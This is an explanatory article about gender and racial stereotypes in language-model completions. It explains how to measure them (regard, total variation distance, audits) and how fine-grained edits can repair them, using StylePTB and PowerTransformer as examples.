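# Editing stereotyped sentences written by language models: word swaps, pronouns, deletions and additions

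## Stereotyped completions and the idea of editing them

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well. To produce text, the program starts with some opening words, called the prompt, adds a likely next word, and repeats the process with the longer text. The text it adds after the prompt is called the completion.

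GPT-2, which the company OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a simple case. It was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI collected the pages by following links on the forum site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. This filter roughly measured whether people found a page interesting, not how the page described women or immigrants. Chat assistants in 2026 go through much more training after learning to predict text, but they still write by predicting what comes next.

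A stereotyped completion links a person's gender, race or other group to a trait, role or event that people commonly attribute to that group. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019), GPT-2 completed "The man worked as" with "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute under the name of Hariya", though neither prompt mentions shops or sex work.

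Stereotyped completions come mainly from the training text. If that text mentions female nurses more often than female builders, a model that predicts it well will rate "nurse" as more likely than "builder" after "The woman worked as a". *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), adds that the data may leave out some groups or lump distinct groups together, and that the training procedure can amplify a bias beyond its level in the data. The GPT-2 page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, describes the training data as containing a lot of unfiltered internet content, "far from neutral".

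The associations can be loose. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) gives the example "He likes yellow. He works as", which models may continue with "school bus driver". The paper also tests gendered objects that are unrelated to the person in the sentence. For example, someone walks past a cosmetics store, and the model has to guess that person's gender. Across nine models, unrelated objects with female associations raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. This makes completions harder to repair, because the word that triggered the stereotype may be in the prompt, which an edit to the completion cannot change.

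Newer models still produce stereotyped text. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, using prompts that differed only in whether the child was a daughter or a son. Words of agency, which describe acting and achieving, were 8.5% more frequent in the stories for sons, while words of communion, which describe warmth and togetherness, were 6.7% less frequent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the largest shift in the balance between the two. Editing can only help where a reader can point to the offending words. These differences in word counts are modest and were measured over tens of thousands of stories, so an editor reading just one story might find nothing to correct.

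### Four small edits

Post-hoc rewriting means changing a text after the model has produced it, without changing the model. The rewrite can be as free as a new draft, or it can be a fine-grained edit, which makes one small, named change and leaves the rest of the sentence as it was.

Suppose a model receives the prompt "The man waited outside" and completes it as "The man waited outside the bank while the crook counted the money." The prompt was neutral, but the completion puts the man near a robbery, perhaps as the lookout. If the name of an ethnic group came before "man", the sentence would express a very familiar kind of stereotype. Four edits could repair the sentence.

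| Edit | Sentence afterwards | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical swap: replace one word with another | The man waited outside the bank while the cashier counted the money. | The crime is gone and the sentence still reads naturally. | A different event now takes place. |
| Pronoun substitution: replace a descriptive noun with a vaguer pronoun | The man waited outside the bank while they counted the money. | Nobody carries the label of criminal. | The reader no longer knows who has the money. |
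| Information removal: delete a word, phrase or clause | The man waited outside the bank. | Nothing objectionable remains. | Half the sentence, and any hint of why he waited. |
| Information addition: insert a given detail, here in place of the deleted clause | The man waited outside the bank for his daughter. | He has an ordinary reason to be there. | Fidelity: the editor made the daughter up. |

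A thesaurus would not list "cashier" under "crook", since the two words are neither synonyms nor antonyms. The first edit works because cashiers belong in banks, which is a fact about banks rather than about the word. The pronoun edit is still ambiguous because a suspicious reader can take "they" to mean robbers. The last edit required the deletion before it, so in practice it is two edits.

All four edits reduce meaning preservation, the degree to which a rewrite keeps the original's meaning. How much this matters depends on where the sentence came from. Replacing "crook" with "cashier" ruins the scene if a novelist asked for a heist, but if the model introduced the crook unprompted, there was little meaning worth preserving.

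### StylePTB

*STYLEPTB* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) presents a large dataset of edits like these for text style transfer, the task of changing how a text is written while keeping its core meaning. Earlier style transfer datasets covered broad changes, such as informal to formal or negative to positive. Lyu and colleagues proposed that many broad changes are chains of small ones. To test this, they tried to reproduce 50 informal-to-formal rewrites and 50 altered Yelp reviews by hand, using only their 21 small edits plus fixes to spelling and capitals. They reproduced 72% of the first set and 82% of the second.

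Lyu and colleagues started from 43,948 sentences in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists have annotated with parse trees, which are diagrams of each sentence's grammar. They dropped the incomplete sentences and kept those of 5 to 12 words, which left 7,719. They then applied the 21 edits wherever they fitted, producing 59,767 pairs of a sentence and its edited version. The edits fall into four families.

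| Family | Edits | What changes | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 8 | A single word | "shift" becomes "displacement" | 25,447 |
| Syntactic | 7 | Tense, voice or the position of a phrase | "urged" becomes "urges" | 19,334 |
| Semantic | 4 | The information in the sentence | "The controls on cooperatives" becomes "The controls" | 13,089 |
| Thematic | 2 | Which part carries the emphasis | "the hot meat is on the table" becomes "the meat on the table is hot" | 1,897 |

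A further 35,887 pairs combine two or more edits, for instance a change of tense together with a deletion.

Word swaps belong to the lexical family, and deletions and additions to the semantic one. Replacing a noun with a pronoun is not among the 21, so the dataset has no examples from which a program could learn it. Lyu and colleagues mention it only when discussing bias, as another technique that may be useful.

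Scripts produced 18 of the 21 edits, using the parse trees and WordNet, a database of English words that records synonyms and antonyms. Paid online workers wrote the other three by hand, including information addition, for which each worker received a sentence and a piece of information to add to it. This information came from Visual Genome, a collection of descriptions of photographs, and often didn't fit the sentence. Only 2,114 of the 4,412 tasks yielded a usable sentence, and workers marked most of the rest as impossible or as nonsense. Some of the usable sentences are also odd. For example, in a sentence about a man whose business is up "from customers replacing old stock", the edit adds that the customers are "waiting to buy seafood".

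Three annotators rated samples of the script-made pairs from 1 to 5 for grammar, preserved content and correct edit, and every average was at least 4.83. The published ratings cover changes of tense, voice and phrase position and the three kinds of deletion, but not the lexical swaps, where the scripts look weakest. In one published example, "revenue estimates were unreliable" becomes "revenue judges were unreliable", because "judge" can be a synonym of "estimate" when both are verbs. The dataset is also less varied than its number of pairs suggests. *Fine-grained Text Style Transfer with Diffusion-Based Language Models* (2023), a later study that trained a model on it, notes that all the pairs come from the same 7,719 sentences and calls both the amount and the diversity of the data very limited.

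The StylePTB paper presents reducing bias near its end, as one of many possible applications. Lyu and colleagues hypothesize that finer control over a model's output could help to reduce stereotypes in it. They took sentences they judged clearly biased, which GPT-2 had written in response to prompts from Sheng and colleagues, and showed how a word swap, a pronoun, a deletion or an addition might fix each one. They also ran a small test with human annotators on 49 sentences about jobs. They call the exercise a "proof-of-concept experiment", which is fair, because a few chosen examples can show that a repair is possible but not how often the same edit would fail on sentences nobody had picked, or how well it would work on the longer and more fluent text of models seven years newer than GPT-2.

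### Why edit the output at all

Editing finished text, or post-hoc rewriting, is the last of several chances to intervene, which Gallegos and colleagues sort by stage. Before training, developers can clean or rebalance the data. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, did this with Wikipedia and found that the stereotype score for the targeted group usually improved while scores for other groups sometimes got worse; in one small model, removing stereotypes about men strengthened those about women. During training, developers can change how the weights adjust, for example by penalizing biased predictions. During decoding, when the model chooses its next word, a filter can lower the probability of harmful words, though Gallegos and colleagues warn that such filters also tend to suppress minority dialects. Changing the prompt is the easiest intervention, but in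 *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), an added instruction not to judge people by race, gender or appearance lowered one model's gender-bias score in story writing only from 27.32 to 25.22.

Editing a finished sentence is practical because it requires no access to the model. Islam (2026) observes in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* that many systems give their users only completed outputs, without the weights, the training data or control over decoding. A publisher that buys text from a commercial model through a web service cannot retrain the model, but it can change a sentence before printing it. A person can also compare the sentence before and after a small edit at a glance, which nobody can do with a change to millions of weights.

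Critics reply that editing outputs treats a symptom. *Position* (2026) argues for deeper remedies and faults output editing for treating bias as a matter of individual words when it is a property of how the whole model generates text. It also warns that a filter against racial stereotypes might remove legitimate discussion of racial inequality. Editing does leave the model unchanged, so its next completion is just as likely to contain a stereotype. But the first objection is weak for a publisher who is responsible for the page and has no control over the model. The second is harder to answer because it concerns the page itself. Gallegos and colleagues share this worry, noting that deciding which outputs to rewrite is a value judgement and that removing every mention of a group can amount to erasing it.

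Any system that rewrites in this way has to find the words that cause the problem, edit them and check the result. Gallegos and colleagues describe one method of finding them, which uses a classifier to label the sentence as biased and then measures which words contributed most to that label. Another method edits the sentence by blanking out the words that reveal a person's group and having a second model fill the gaps. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) presents a toolkit that does both the finding and the editing. It marks each suspect phrase, names the type of bias and its severity, explains the problem and suggests a replacement. It also supplies a neutral rewrite of the full text. Its developers tested it on 175 biased and 175 unbiased texts. The unbiased texts are essential because, without them, a tool that rewrote every text would appear to perform very well.

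Checking the result is the easiest step to do badly. The usual loop is to score the text for bias, rewrite it, and keep the rewrite if the score improves. Islam points out that this is circular if the same score is used both to choose rewrites and to grade the final result, since some improvement is then certain, whatever has happened to the text. The system in that study therefore uses two LLM judges, large language models that score text in place of human annotators. One helps to select rewrites, which must also stay close to the original in wording and length; otherwise the original is kept. The other rates only the final versions. The study's tests on climate messages written for different audiences showed why a separate judge was needed. Narrowing the gap between two messages on a word-based score of persuasive force made independent judges rate them as less alike.

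## When a sentence counts as stereotyped

Anyone who repairs stereotyped completions first has to decide which sentences need repair. Given the prompt "The woman worked as", a model might write "The woman worked as a prostitute", which would be demeaning even if the model had written it only once. It might also write "The woman worked as a nurse", which is unobjectionable on its own, since many women are nurses and nursing is a respected job. Any fault would lie in the model writing "nurse" much more often about women than about men, which a reader can't tell from one sentence.

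The prostitute sentence shows sentence-level bias, a stereotype that a reader can find in a single sentence. The nurse sentence may be part of a group-level bias, a difference in how a model writes about two groups that is visible only across many sentences. Each can occur without the other. A model that described everyone as a criminal would write demeaning sentences but treat all groups alike. If a model made every woman a nurse and every man an engineer, its writing would show group-level bias even though there might be no single sentence worth correcting. All four edits work on one sentence at a time, so they suit sentence-level bias far better than group-level bias.

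### Measuring the difference between groups

A simple measure of group-level bias is the total variation distance, or TV. A researcher runs the same prompt many times for women and many times for men, records the share of completions that name each job, and computes

TV = ½ × Σ |P(job | woman) − P(job | man)|

Here P(job | woman) is the share of completions about women that name the job, and Σ means adding up over all jobs. TV is 0 if both groups get the same mix of jobs, and 1 if no job appears in both. Suppose a model uses only three jobs:

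| Job | Share for women | Share for men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Driver | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Clerk | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.8, and half of that is 0.4. Halving avoids counting the same gap twice, since a woman who isn't a nurse must have another job. An editor with 100 completions about women would have to change 40 nurses into drivers to match the completions about men. Each of those 40 sentences reads well, and the editor has no reason to change one nurse rather than another.

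TV doesn't measure how different the jobs are from each other. If the men were surgeons instead of drivers, TV would still be 0.4, though the gap in prestige would be much wider. Small samples also inflate TV, because two sets of ten completions, one about each group, will usually differ somewhat by chance.

Some audits use Cramér's V instead, which measures how strongly two sets of categories go together:

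V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

In this formula, n is the number of people described, k and r are the numbers of categories (here three jobs and two genders), and χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if job and gender were unrelated. With 100 women and 100 men, the example above gives a V of about 0.52. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) rescales V against conventional thresholds for small, medium and large effects, so scores can exceed 1, and labels scores above 1 very high bias.

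### Regard

Sheng and colleagues scored each sentence and compared the scores across groups. They introduced a measure called regard, which is how positively or negatively a text makes a group of people appear. They did so because two popular programs for estimating sentiment, the overall tone of a text, rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. A sentence can have positive sentiment and negative regard, as in "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", or the reverse, as in "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone".

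Sheng and colleagues combined ten sentence openings with six groups in three pairs, which were women and men, Black and White people, and gay and straight people. Five openings were about respect, such as "was known for", and five were about jobs, such as "worked as" and "earned money by". GPT-2 and an older Google model completed the 60 prompts many times. The researchers cut each completion to one sentence, scored it with the sentiment program VADER, and drew three positive and three negative samples for every prompt, 360 in all. They then replaced the group with "XYZ" so that annotators' feelings about the group would not affect their ratings. The study's published examples still contain "his" and "her", so if they are typical, the masking was incomplete.

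Three annotators labelled every sample for sentiment and for regard. Regard had six categories: positive, negative, neutral (no impact), two kinds of mixed, and nonsense. Agreement on regard was 0.49 across all six categories and 0.67 across the first three. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The higher figure leaves out harder cases, such as the sentence about "a well-known escort who made enough money to afford a penthouse suite", which the guidelines call mixed. The researchers dropped samples whose majority label fell outside the first three categories, which left 302.

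Sentiment was a good substitute for regard in the respect openings, where the annotators' labels for the two had a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 means an identical ordering). For the job openings the correlation was 0.70, and it fell to 0.54 when the sentiment scores came from VADER instead of people. Sentences about respect are full of adjectives that reveal their tone, while those about jobs are plainly worded, and what they imply about a person depends on what readers think of the job.

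Sheng and colleagues used 212 of the labelled sentences to train a regard classifier, a program that assigns the labels automatically. It was right about 79% of the time on job sentences, though the test set held only 30 sentences in total. They then ran it on 500 new completions for each group and each type of opening. In job sentences, GPT-2 wrote more negatively about women, Black people and gay people. In respect sentences, it wrote more negatively about men, Black people and gay people. Averaging the gender scores over both types of opening would have hidden much of the gender gap, because the gap changed direction.

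### Three ways to flag a sentence

A program could pick out the sentences to edit by looking for words on a list, applying a regard classifier, or asking a human reader. The table compares these three methods on five sentences, assuming the list contains typically female jobs and words for crime and sex work.

| Sentence | Word list | Regard | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman worked as a waitress at the hotel down the street. | Flags "waitress" | Neutral | Probably accepts it |
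| The White man was a major bully. | Finds nothing | Negative | Unflattering, but no familiar stereotype |
| The Black man had a stocky build and wore a dark hoodie. | Finds nothing | Neutral | Probably flags it |
| The gay person was known for his love of dancing. | Finds nothing | Probably positive | Probably flags it |
| She is a finance manager and she is married to a doctor. | Finds nothing | Neutral or positive | Readers will differ |

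The first three sentences come from Sheng and colleagues, with "XYZ" changed back to a group, and the fourth is the start of a GPT-2 completion they published. The regard column gives the label their rules require or suggest. A real classifier would mislabel some of these sentences.

A word list is easy to use and inspect, but it ignores how a sentence uses the words, so it would flag "The woman was a lawyer who defended prostitutes". Graded versions score a sentence by how close it is to the listed words. Lyu and colleagues picked their 49 job sentences with a related rule based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, compiled about 200 stereotypically male words, such as "decisive", and about 200 stereotypically female ones, such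 as "empathetic". They put each word into short sentences, converted the sentences into numbers, and averaged these into a male and a female reference point. A new sentence scores as male-stereotyped if it is closer to the male point. This method can catch words that are not on the list, but a sentence that calls a man nurturing scores as female-stereotyped even though it defies the stereotype.

Kumar and colleagues checked the method by showing three annotators 100 pairs of stories. One story in each pair came from a prompt that gave the character a personality. The annotators judged that story the more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs. These figures don't measure how often the score agreed with the annotators.

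A different weakness of regard classifiers is that they respond mostly to the person's job. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, ran a later version of Sheng and colleagues' classifier on stories about workers in 15 occupations. Stories about teachers had the highest average regard, 2.15 standard deviations above stories about mechanics, which had the lowest. Before the model's later training, stories about women scored only 0.20 higher than stories about men. An editor who rewrote the stories with the lowest regard would therefore mainly be rewriting stories about mechanics.

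Masking can hide a stereotype, as it does in the hoodie sentence. Annotators who see only "XYZ" have no reason to object to a hoodie, because the stereotype lies in the combination of the clothes and the group. Showing the group to annotators, whether human or automatic, is also risky. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, had 19 language models rate texts that contained names associated with different races. Eighteen rated texts with Black-associated names as more aggressive. A flagging program will miss many stereotypes if the group is masked, but it may apply the stereotypes it is supposed to detect if the group is shown.

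Most stereotype detectors process the whole sentence despite that risk. The one that Zheng and colleagues used to clean Wikipedia scored 0.98 out of 1 on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of sentences that people wrote to express stereotypes. The score reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The hoodie sentence is less blatant than most sentences written to express stereotypes, so a detector would probably do worse on text like it.

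Human readers notice more, but they can also find a pattern that isn't there, so even a careful reader needs counts to know which details models attach to one group more than another. The finance manager example comes from *Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models freely completed sentences about jobs in English and Italian. Two annotators labelled 4,500 of the completions. The English ones turned to personal details, such as a woman's husband, in 23% of cases for "she" and 21% for "he", a very small difference for a reader who might object to such a sentence. Physical appearance is a better reason for suspicion, since it was the topic of 4% of completions about women and 1% of those about men.

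### What current models write

Models trained to act as assistants write about women much more often than GPT-2 did. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only five. When they ran GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, for comparison, 82% of the main characters were male.

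The paper's title refers to a second finding by Chen and colleagues. The occupations, ranked by their share of male characters, fell in an order that resembled people's ratings of which jobs seem masculine, and in all ten models this order matched those ratings better than it matched US employment data. The share of women can rise while stereotypes stay unchanged, because the audit counts the genders within each job, whereas TV compares the mix of jobs among women with the mix among men. For example, if the nurse is a woman in 95 of 100 stories about nurses, and the engineer is a woman in 60 of 100 stories about engineers, women are the majority in both jobs. But 61% of the women are nurses, compared with 11% of the men, so TV is 0.50, higher than in the earlier example.

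van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, measured the overcorrection against US labour statistics. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations. The models tended to settle on one gender per job. For DeepSeek and Mistral, every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender. In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and 20 of these reversals favoured women. About 23% of US chefs are women, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, compared with 15% in the workforce. Changing a woman's job from nurse to engineer might still look like a sensible repair to someone reading a single Gemini profile, but done routinely it would push the model's engineers even further from reality.

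Chen and colleagues suspected that the shift came from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but GPT-2 XL differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. Gadhia and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing one small open model, OLMo 3, after each stage of its training. They recorded which gender the model chose for a worker whose gender was unstated. Compared with the version that had only learned to predict text, the odds that the model chose a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable solutions. Carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male. The example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of their mentions of the 15 jobs were associated with men, so the data don't explain the change. Later training evidently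 produces the shift in this model, but nobody has shown that developers intended it.

The distortions are larger for race. Averaged over jobs and models, van der Linden and colleagues found White workers 31 percentage points below their real share and Black workers 9 points below, with Hispanic workers 17 points above and Asian workers 12 points above. Black workers' real share is much smaller than White workers', so a 9-point drop nearly removes them from many occupations. Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) also reports larger gaps for ethnicity (above 10%) than for gender (about 2%). That study counted characters in batches of stories, which may have let the models balance one character against another. Van der Linden and colleagues requested each profile separately to prevent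 this.

Tone can hide such differences, as the distinction between sentiment and regard suggests. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), texts about Black people had the most positive median sentiment of any racial group in three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This could be an overcorrection, but a positive text can still portray people's lives narrowly. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked four chatbots to continue short story openings about characters with South African names. The character named Nompilo Tshuma lived in a poor area and drew strength from her family's sacrifices, while the character with the Afrikaner name Schalk had a plan and a bursary. The study covers only 96 stories, which the two researchers interpreted themselves, and they call the findings suggestive. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), an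 audit of AI companion characters, similarly reports that Asian characters were consistently submissive, while White characters varied most.

Newer models don't always stereotype less. Cao and colleagues had 12 models invent 10,000 people each and measured how strongly traits such as gender and ethnicity were associated with occupation, education, social class and interests. The average score rose from 0.678 for GPT-4o to 0.950 for GPT-5. The link between gender and occupation rose from 0.939 to 1.066, and the link between ethnicity and occupation from 0.796 to 1.368. These associations appeared even though the prompt asked for "diverse" profiles, which should have weakened them.

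*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence, with about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the model to supply the others. The study kept pairs of traits whose association was statistically reliable and in which the second trait was at least twice as common among characters with the first trait as among characters overall. The nurse example would miss this threshold, because with equal numbers of women and men, women are nurses only 1.67 times as often as characters overall. A panel of 247 people in Britain then rated the pairs, and each model had produced between 20 and 45 that the panel considered harmful. All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often, and 12 gave Jewish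 characters jobs in finance unusually often. These are patterns across many stories. A single story about a Jewish banker may be entirely innocent, so a sentence editor would have no reason to change it.

The models also rated the pairs, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the panel's. They rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and stereotypes about age, religion, income and immigration status as less harmful. A program that relies on a language model to choose which sentences to repair will probably be strictest about gender and most likely to miss stereotypes in the other four categories. However, almost 90% of the panel was White, and another panel might have judged the pairs differently.

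Some group-level differences appear in text that mentions no group. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One used features that linguists find more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other was more direct. The four models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, generally answered the first style in plainer and less formal language. Signing the request with a man's or a woman's name had no such effect. An email produced this way contains no stereotype to edit, and its recipient has no second version to compare it with.

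## Swapping a word for a synonym, an antonym or a stronger verb

Swapping a word is the simplest of the four edits to program, since it requires little more than a dictionary. It suits sentences whose stereotype depends on a single word, like "crook" in the bank sentence. Whether the swap helps depends on how the new word relates to the old one.

### Looking up the replacement

To make a rule-based swap, a script first uses the sentence's parse tree to find a word of the kind it handles, such as a noun. It then looks the word up in WordNet, which groups synonyms into sets, with a separate set for each sense of a word. "Bank" appears in one set for the lender and in another for the land beside a river. The script takes a new word from the set for the right sense, or follows a link to an antonym. Finally, it puts the new word in the same form as the old one, so that "urged" becomes "pressed"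 rather than "press".

Picking the right set is the hard part, because WordNet lists the senses of a word but doesn't show which one the writer meant. Lyu and colleagues give one example for each of their eight lexical edits, and four of the eight are wrong. One changes revenue "estimates" to revenue "judges", and the table shows the other three.

| Before | After | The error |
|---|---|---|
| the sole underwriter for the offering | the sole investment-banker for the oblation | An oblation is an offering to a god. This offering was a sale of securities. |
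| another night of original series | another night of unoriginal series | "Original" probably meant newly made for television. The antonym is an insult. |
| similar bans | alike bans | The sense is right, but "alike" can't stand before a noun. |

"Judges" came from an edit that picks the most frequent synonym, which favours words with many senses because they turn up often. "Oblation" came from an edit that picks the least frequent synonym, which favours words that few readers know. Lyu and colleagues left word swaps out of their tests of trained models because they said fixed substitutions work best for such edits. Their human ratings omit the swaps too, so the largest family of edits in StylePTB has no published error rate.

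### From "victim" to "beneficiary"

A proofreader will notice an out-of-place word, such as "oblation" in a sentence about Merrill Lynch, but a swap that reads well is harder to judge. To show how a swap might reduce bias, Lyu and colleagues took a GPT-2 sentence about a Black man who "drove a car to a house where the victim had a family member". They replaced "victim" with "beneficiary" and labelled the change an antonym replacement.

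In the original sentence, "victim" suggests a crime and therefore a culprit, and the man is the only person who does anything. A reader who associates Black men with crime will take him for the culprit, even though the sentence doesn't accuse him of anything. "Beneficiary" suggests a will or an insurance policy, so the man could be a lawyer or a relative. The swap makes his drive innocent by changing the event in the background, while the words about him stay the same.

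A true synonym can't remove the stereotype, because it refers to the same thing as the original word, and here that thing is the problem. "Injured party" would keep the harm and therefore the suspicion. An antonym must differ from the original word in at least one respect. If the stereotype depends on that respect, the swap removes the stereotype, but the sentence then describes a different event.

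However, "victim" has more than one opposite. It could be "beneficiary", someone who gains instead of losing, or "culprit", someone who does harm instead of suffering it. If the man had driven to a house where "the culprit" had a family member, the sentence would still imply a crime, and the man might be the culprit. A script that picked opposites at random would sometimes make the sentence worse.

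Readers can try the same reasoning on the sentences below. The first two come from the work of Sheng and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Sentence | With a synonym | With an opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The woman worked as a babysitter. | "Childminder" is the same job. | The word has no opposite. |
| The gay person was known for his love of dancing. | "Fondness for" changes nothing. | "Hatred of" reverses the claim, but dancing still defines him. |
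| The refugee stole a bicycle. | "Pinched" is still theft. | "Returned" makes a reader ask how he came to have it. "Bought" is harmless. |
| The woman was timid in meetings. | "Shy" is the same trait. | "Bold" removes the stereotype. |

None of the synonyms helps. The antonyms work better, but only "bold" and "bought" repair their sentences cleanly, and "bought" is one of two candidates. Job names are the hardest to fix this way because they rarely have antonyms, and half the prompts in Sheng and colleagues' study were about jobs. Replacing "waitress" with a gender-neutral title such as "server" still leaves the woman in the same job. StylePTB is little help here because about 82% of its word-swap pairs replace a word with a synonym.

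A near-synonym may be enough, however, to remove a stereotype that lies in a word's tone rather than in the event it describes. If "The woman nagged the plumber about the leak" becomes "The woman reminded the plumber about the leak", the conversation is much the same but the woman no longer seems tiresome.

Lyu and colleagues picked the "beneficiary" example by hand, so it is not evidence of how often a swap works. Their small test on sentences about jobs used a deletion followed by an addition, so they did not measure how word swaps affect bias or how any edit affects racial stereotypes.

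### Stronger verbs

Verbs like "nagged" describe an event and also imply something about the people involved. Linguists record such implications in connotation frames. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) gives the example of "defeated", which implies that its subject has power, whereas "survived" suggests vulnerability. It also recounts a 2017 study of film scripts, which found that female characters often had less power and agency than male ones. Agency means the capacity to act on one's surroundings on purpose, so someone who takes a book from a friend shows more agency than someone who receives one.

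Ma, Sap and colleagues (2020), in *PowerTransformer*, built a system that raises or lowers a character's agency by changing verbs. Their first example turns "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" into "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor". Despite its name, the system controls agency and not power. It relies on a list of some 2,000 verbs that people had labelled as showing positive, neutral or negative agency, and it works in four steps:

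1. Count the listed verbs in the sentence and give the sentence the level that most of them have.
2. Blank out the verbs that signal that level. "Darla wanted a soft drink" becomes "Darla ___ a soft drink".
3. Give a language model the blanked sentence and the desired level.
4. Let the model write a full sentence, while raising the probability of listed verbs that have the desired level.

Ma and colleagues trained the model without pairs of biased and repaired sentences. They took 10,721 sentences from short everyday stories, blanked the verbs, and trained the model to restore each original sentence given its level. The model learns how the level relates to the missing verb, so a user can then ask for a different level. A model trained only on this task would mostly fill blanks, so they added 45,000 pairs of paraphrases from film and television subtitles. Here the model had to produce one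 sentence of each pair from a blanked version of the other, which taught it to reword more than the verb. Training minimized the sum of the errors on the two tasks.

The fourth step is called boosting. At each position in the sentence, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, l. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Boosting changes the scores first:

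P(next word) = softmax(l + β × A × w)

A is a table with a row for each word and a column for each of the three levels of agency. A listed verb has a 1 in the column for its level, and all other entries are 0. The vector w picks out the column for the desired level. A × w is therefore 1 for verbs of that level and 0 for all other words, and β multiplies this value. Ma and colleagues tried eight values of β up to 10 and chose 5, which steered the text well without making it repetitive.

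Adding 5 to a word's score multiplies its odds against any word without a boost by e⁵, or about 148. Suppose the model considers three verbs for Darla, the user wants high agency, and only "ordered" is on the high-agency list:

| Verb | Probability before | Weight after boosting | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| wanted | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| liked | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ordered | 0.02 | 0.02 × 148 = 2.97 | 0.75 |

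The system then draws only from the most likely words that together reach a probability of 0.4. In this example, it would always write "wanted" before boosting and always "ordered" afterwards. A verb that fits the sentence badly still has little chance. If "invaded" started at one in a million, the boost would raise it to about 148 in a million at most. The advantage over a dictionary lookup is that the model's scores take account of the rest of the sentence.

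Ma and colleagues also tested a version that gave the model a replacement verb, the listed verb closest in meaning to the original. It turned "After the party I headed home" into "after the party i faced home". "Face" can be a synonym of "head" when both describe a direction, so this is the same kind of sense error that produced "revenue judges".

### How well it worked

The system reached the target agency level 86% of the time on test sentences that had to move from low agency to high, or from high to low. On a separate development set, a model trained only on paraphrases reached it 30% of the time. Adding the blank-filling task raised this to 77%, and boosting raised it to 89%.

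These percentages are calculated with the same verb list that steers the system, so boosting raises them partly by design. A rewrite can also reach the target without keeping the original meaning. A rival system in the same test, which translated sentences into French and back, reached the target 88% of the time. It turned "Allie was failing science class" into "do you want me ?", which counted as a success because the verb list rates it as high in agency.

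The human ratings are therefore more informative. Ma and colleagues took 100 test sentences and produced a version for each of the three agency levels. Three paid online workers then compared each pair of versions from two systems side by side. They marked 63% of the translation system's sentences as gibberish, against 3% to 7% for the other systems. They preferred PowerTransformer to all its rivals for reaching the requested agency. For preserving meaning, however, they preferred the same system without boosting, which pushes the output more strongly towards a target verb.

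Pairs of workers agreed 75% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.52. Workers choosing between two sentences at random would agree about half the time, so both figures put agreement roughly halfway between chance and perfect. That much agreement is enough to rank systems over many sentences but not to settle whether a particular sentence improved. The workers also judged only agency and meaning, not whether a sentence had become less stereotyped.

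Ma and colleagues then applied the system to 767 film scripts. Women made up 32% of the characters whose gender a program could infer, and were mentioned in an average of 27 passages each, compared with 34 for men. The researchers used the system to rewrite only the sentences about women, with higher agency as the target. To measure the effect, they used a statistical model to predict a character's gender from the number of high-agency and low-agency verbs, allowing for how much text the character gets. A positive coefficient means that the verbs are associated with men. After rewriting, the coefficient for high-agency verbs went from 1.2 to −62.6, and the one for low-agency verbs from −0.3 to 8.7.

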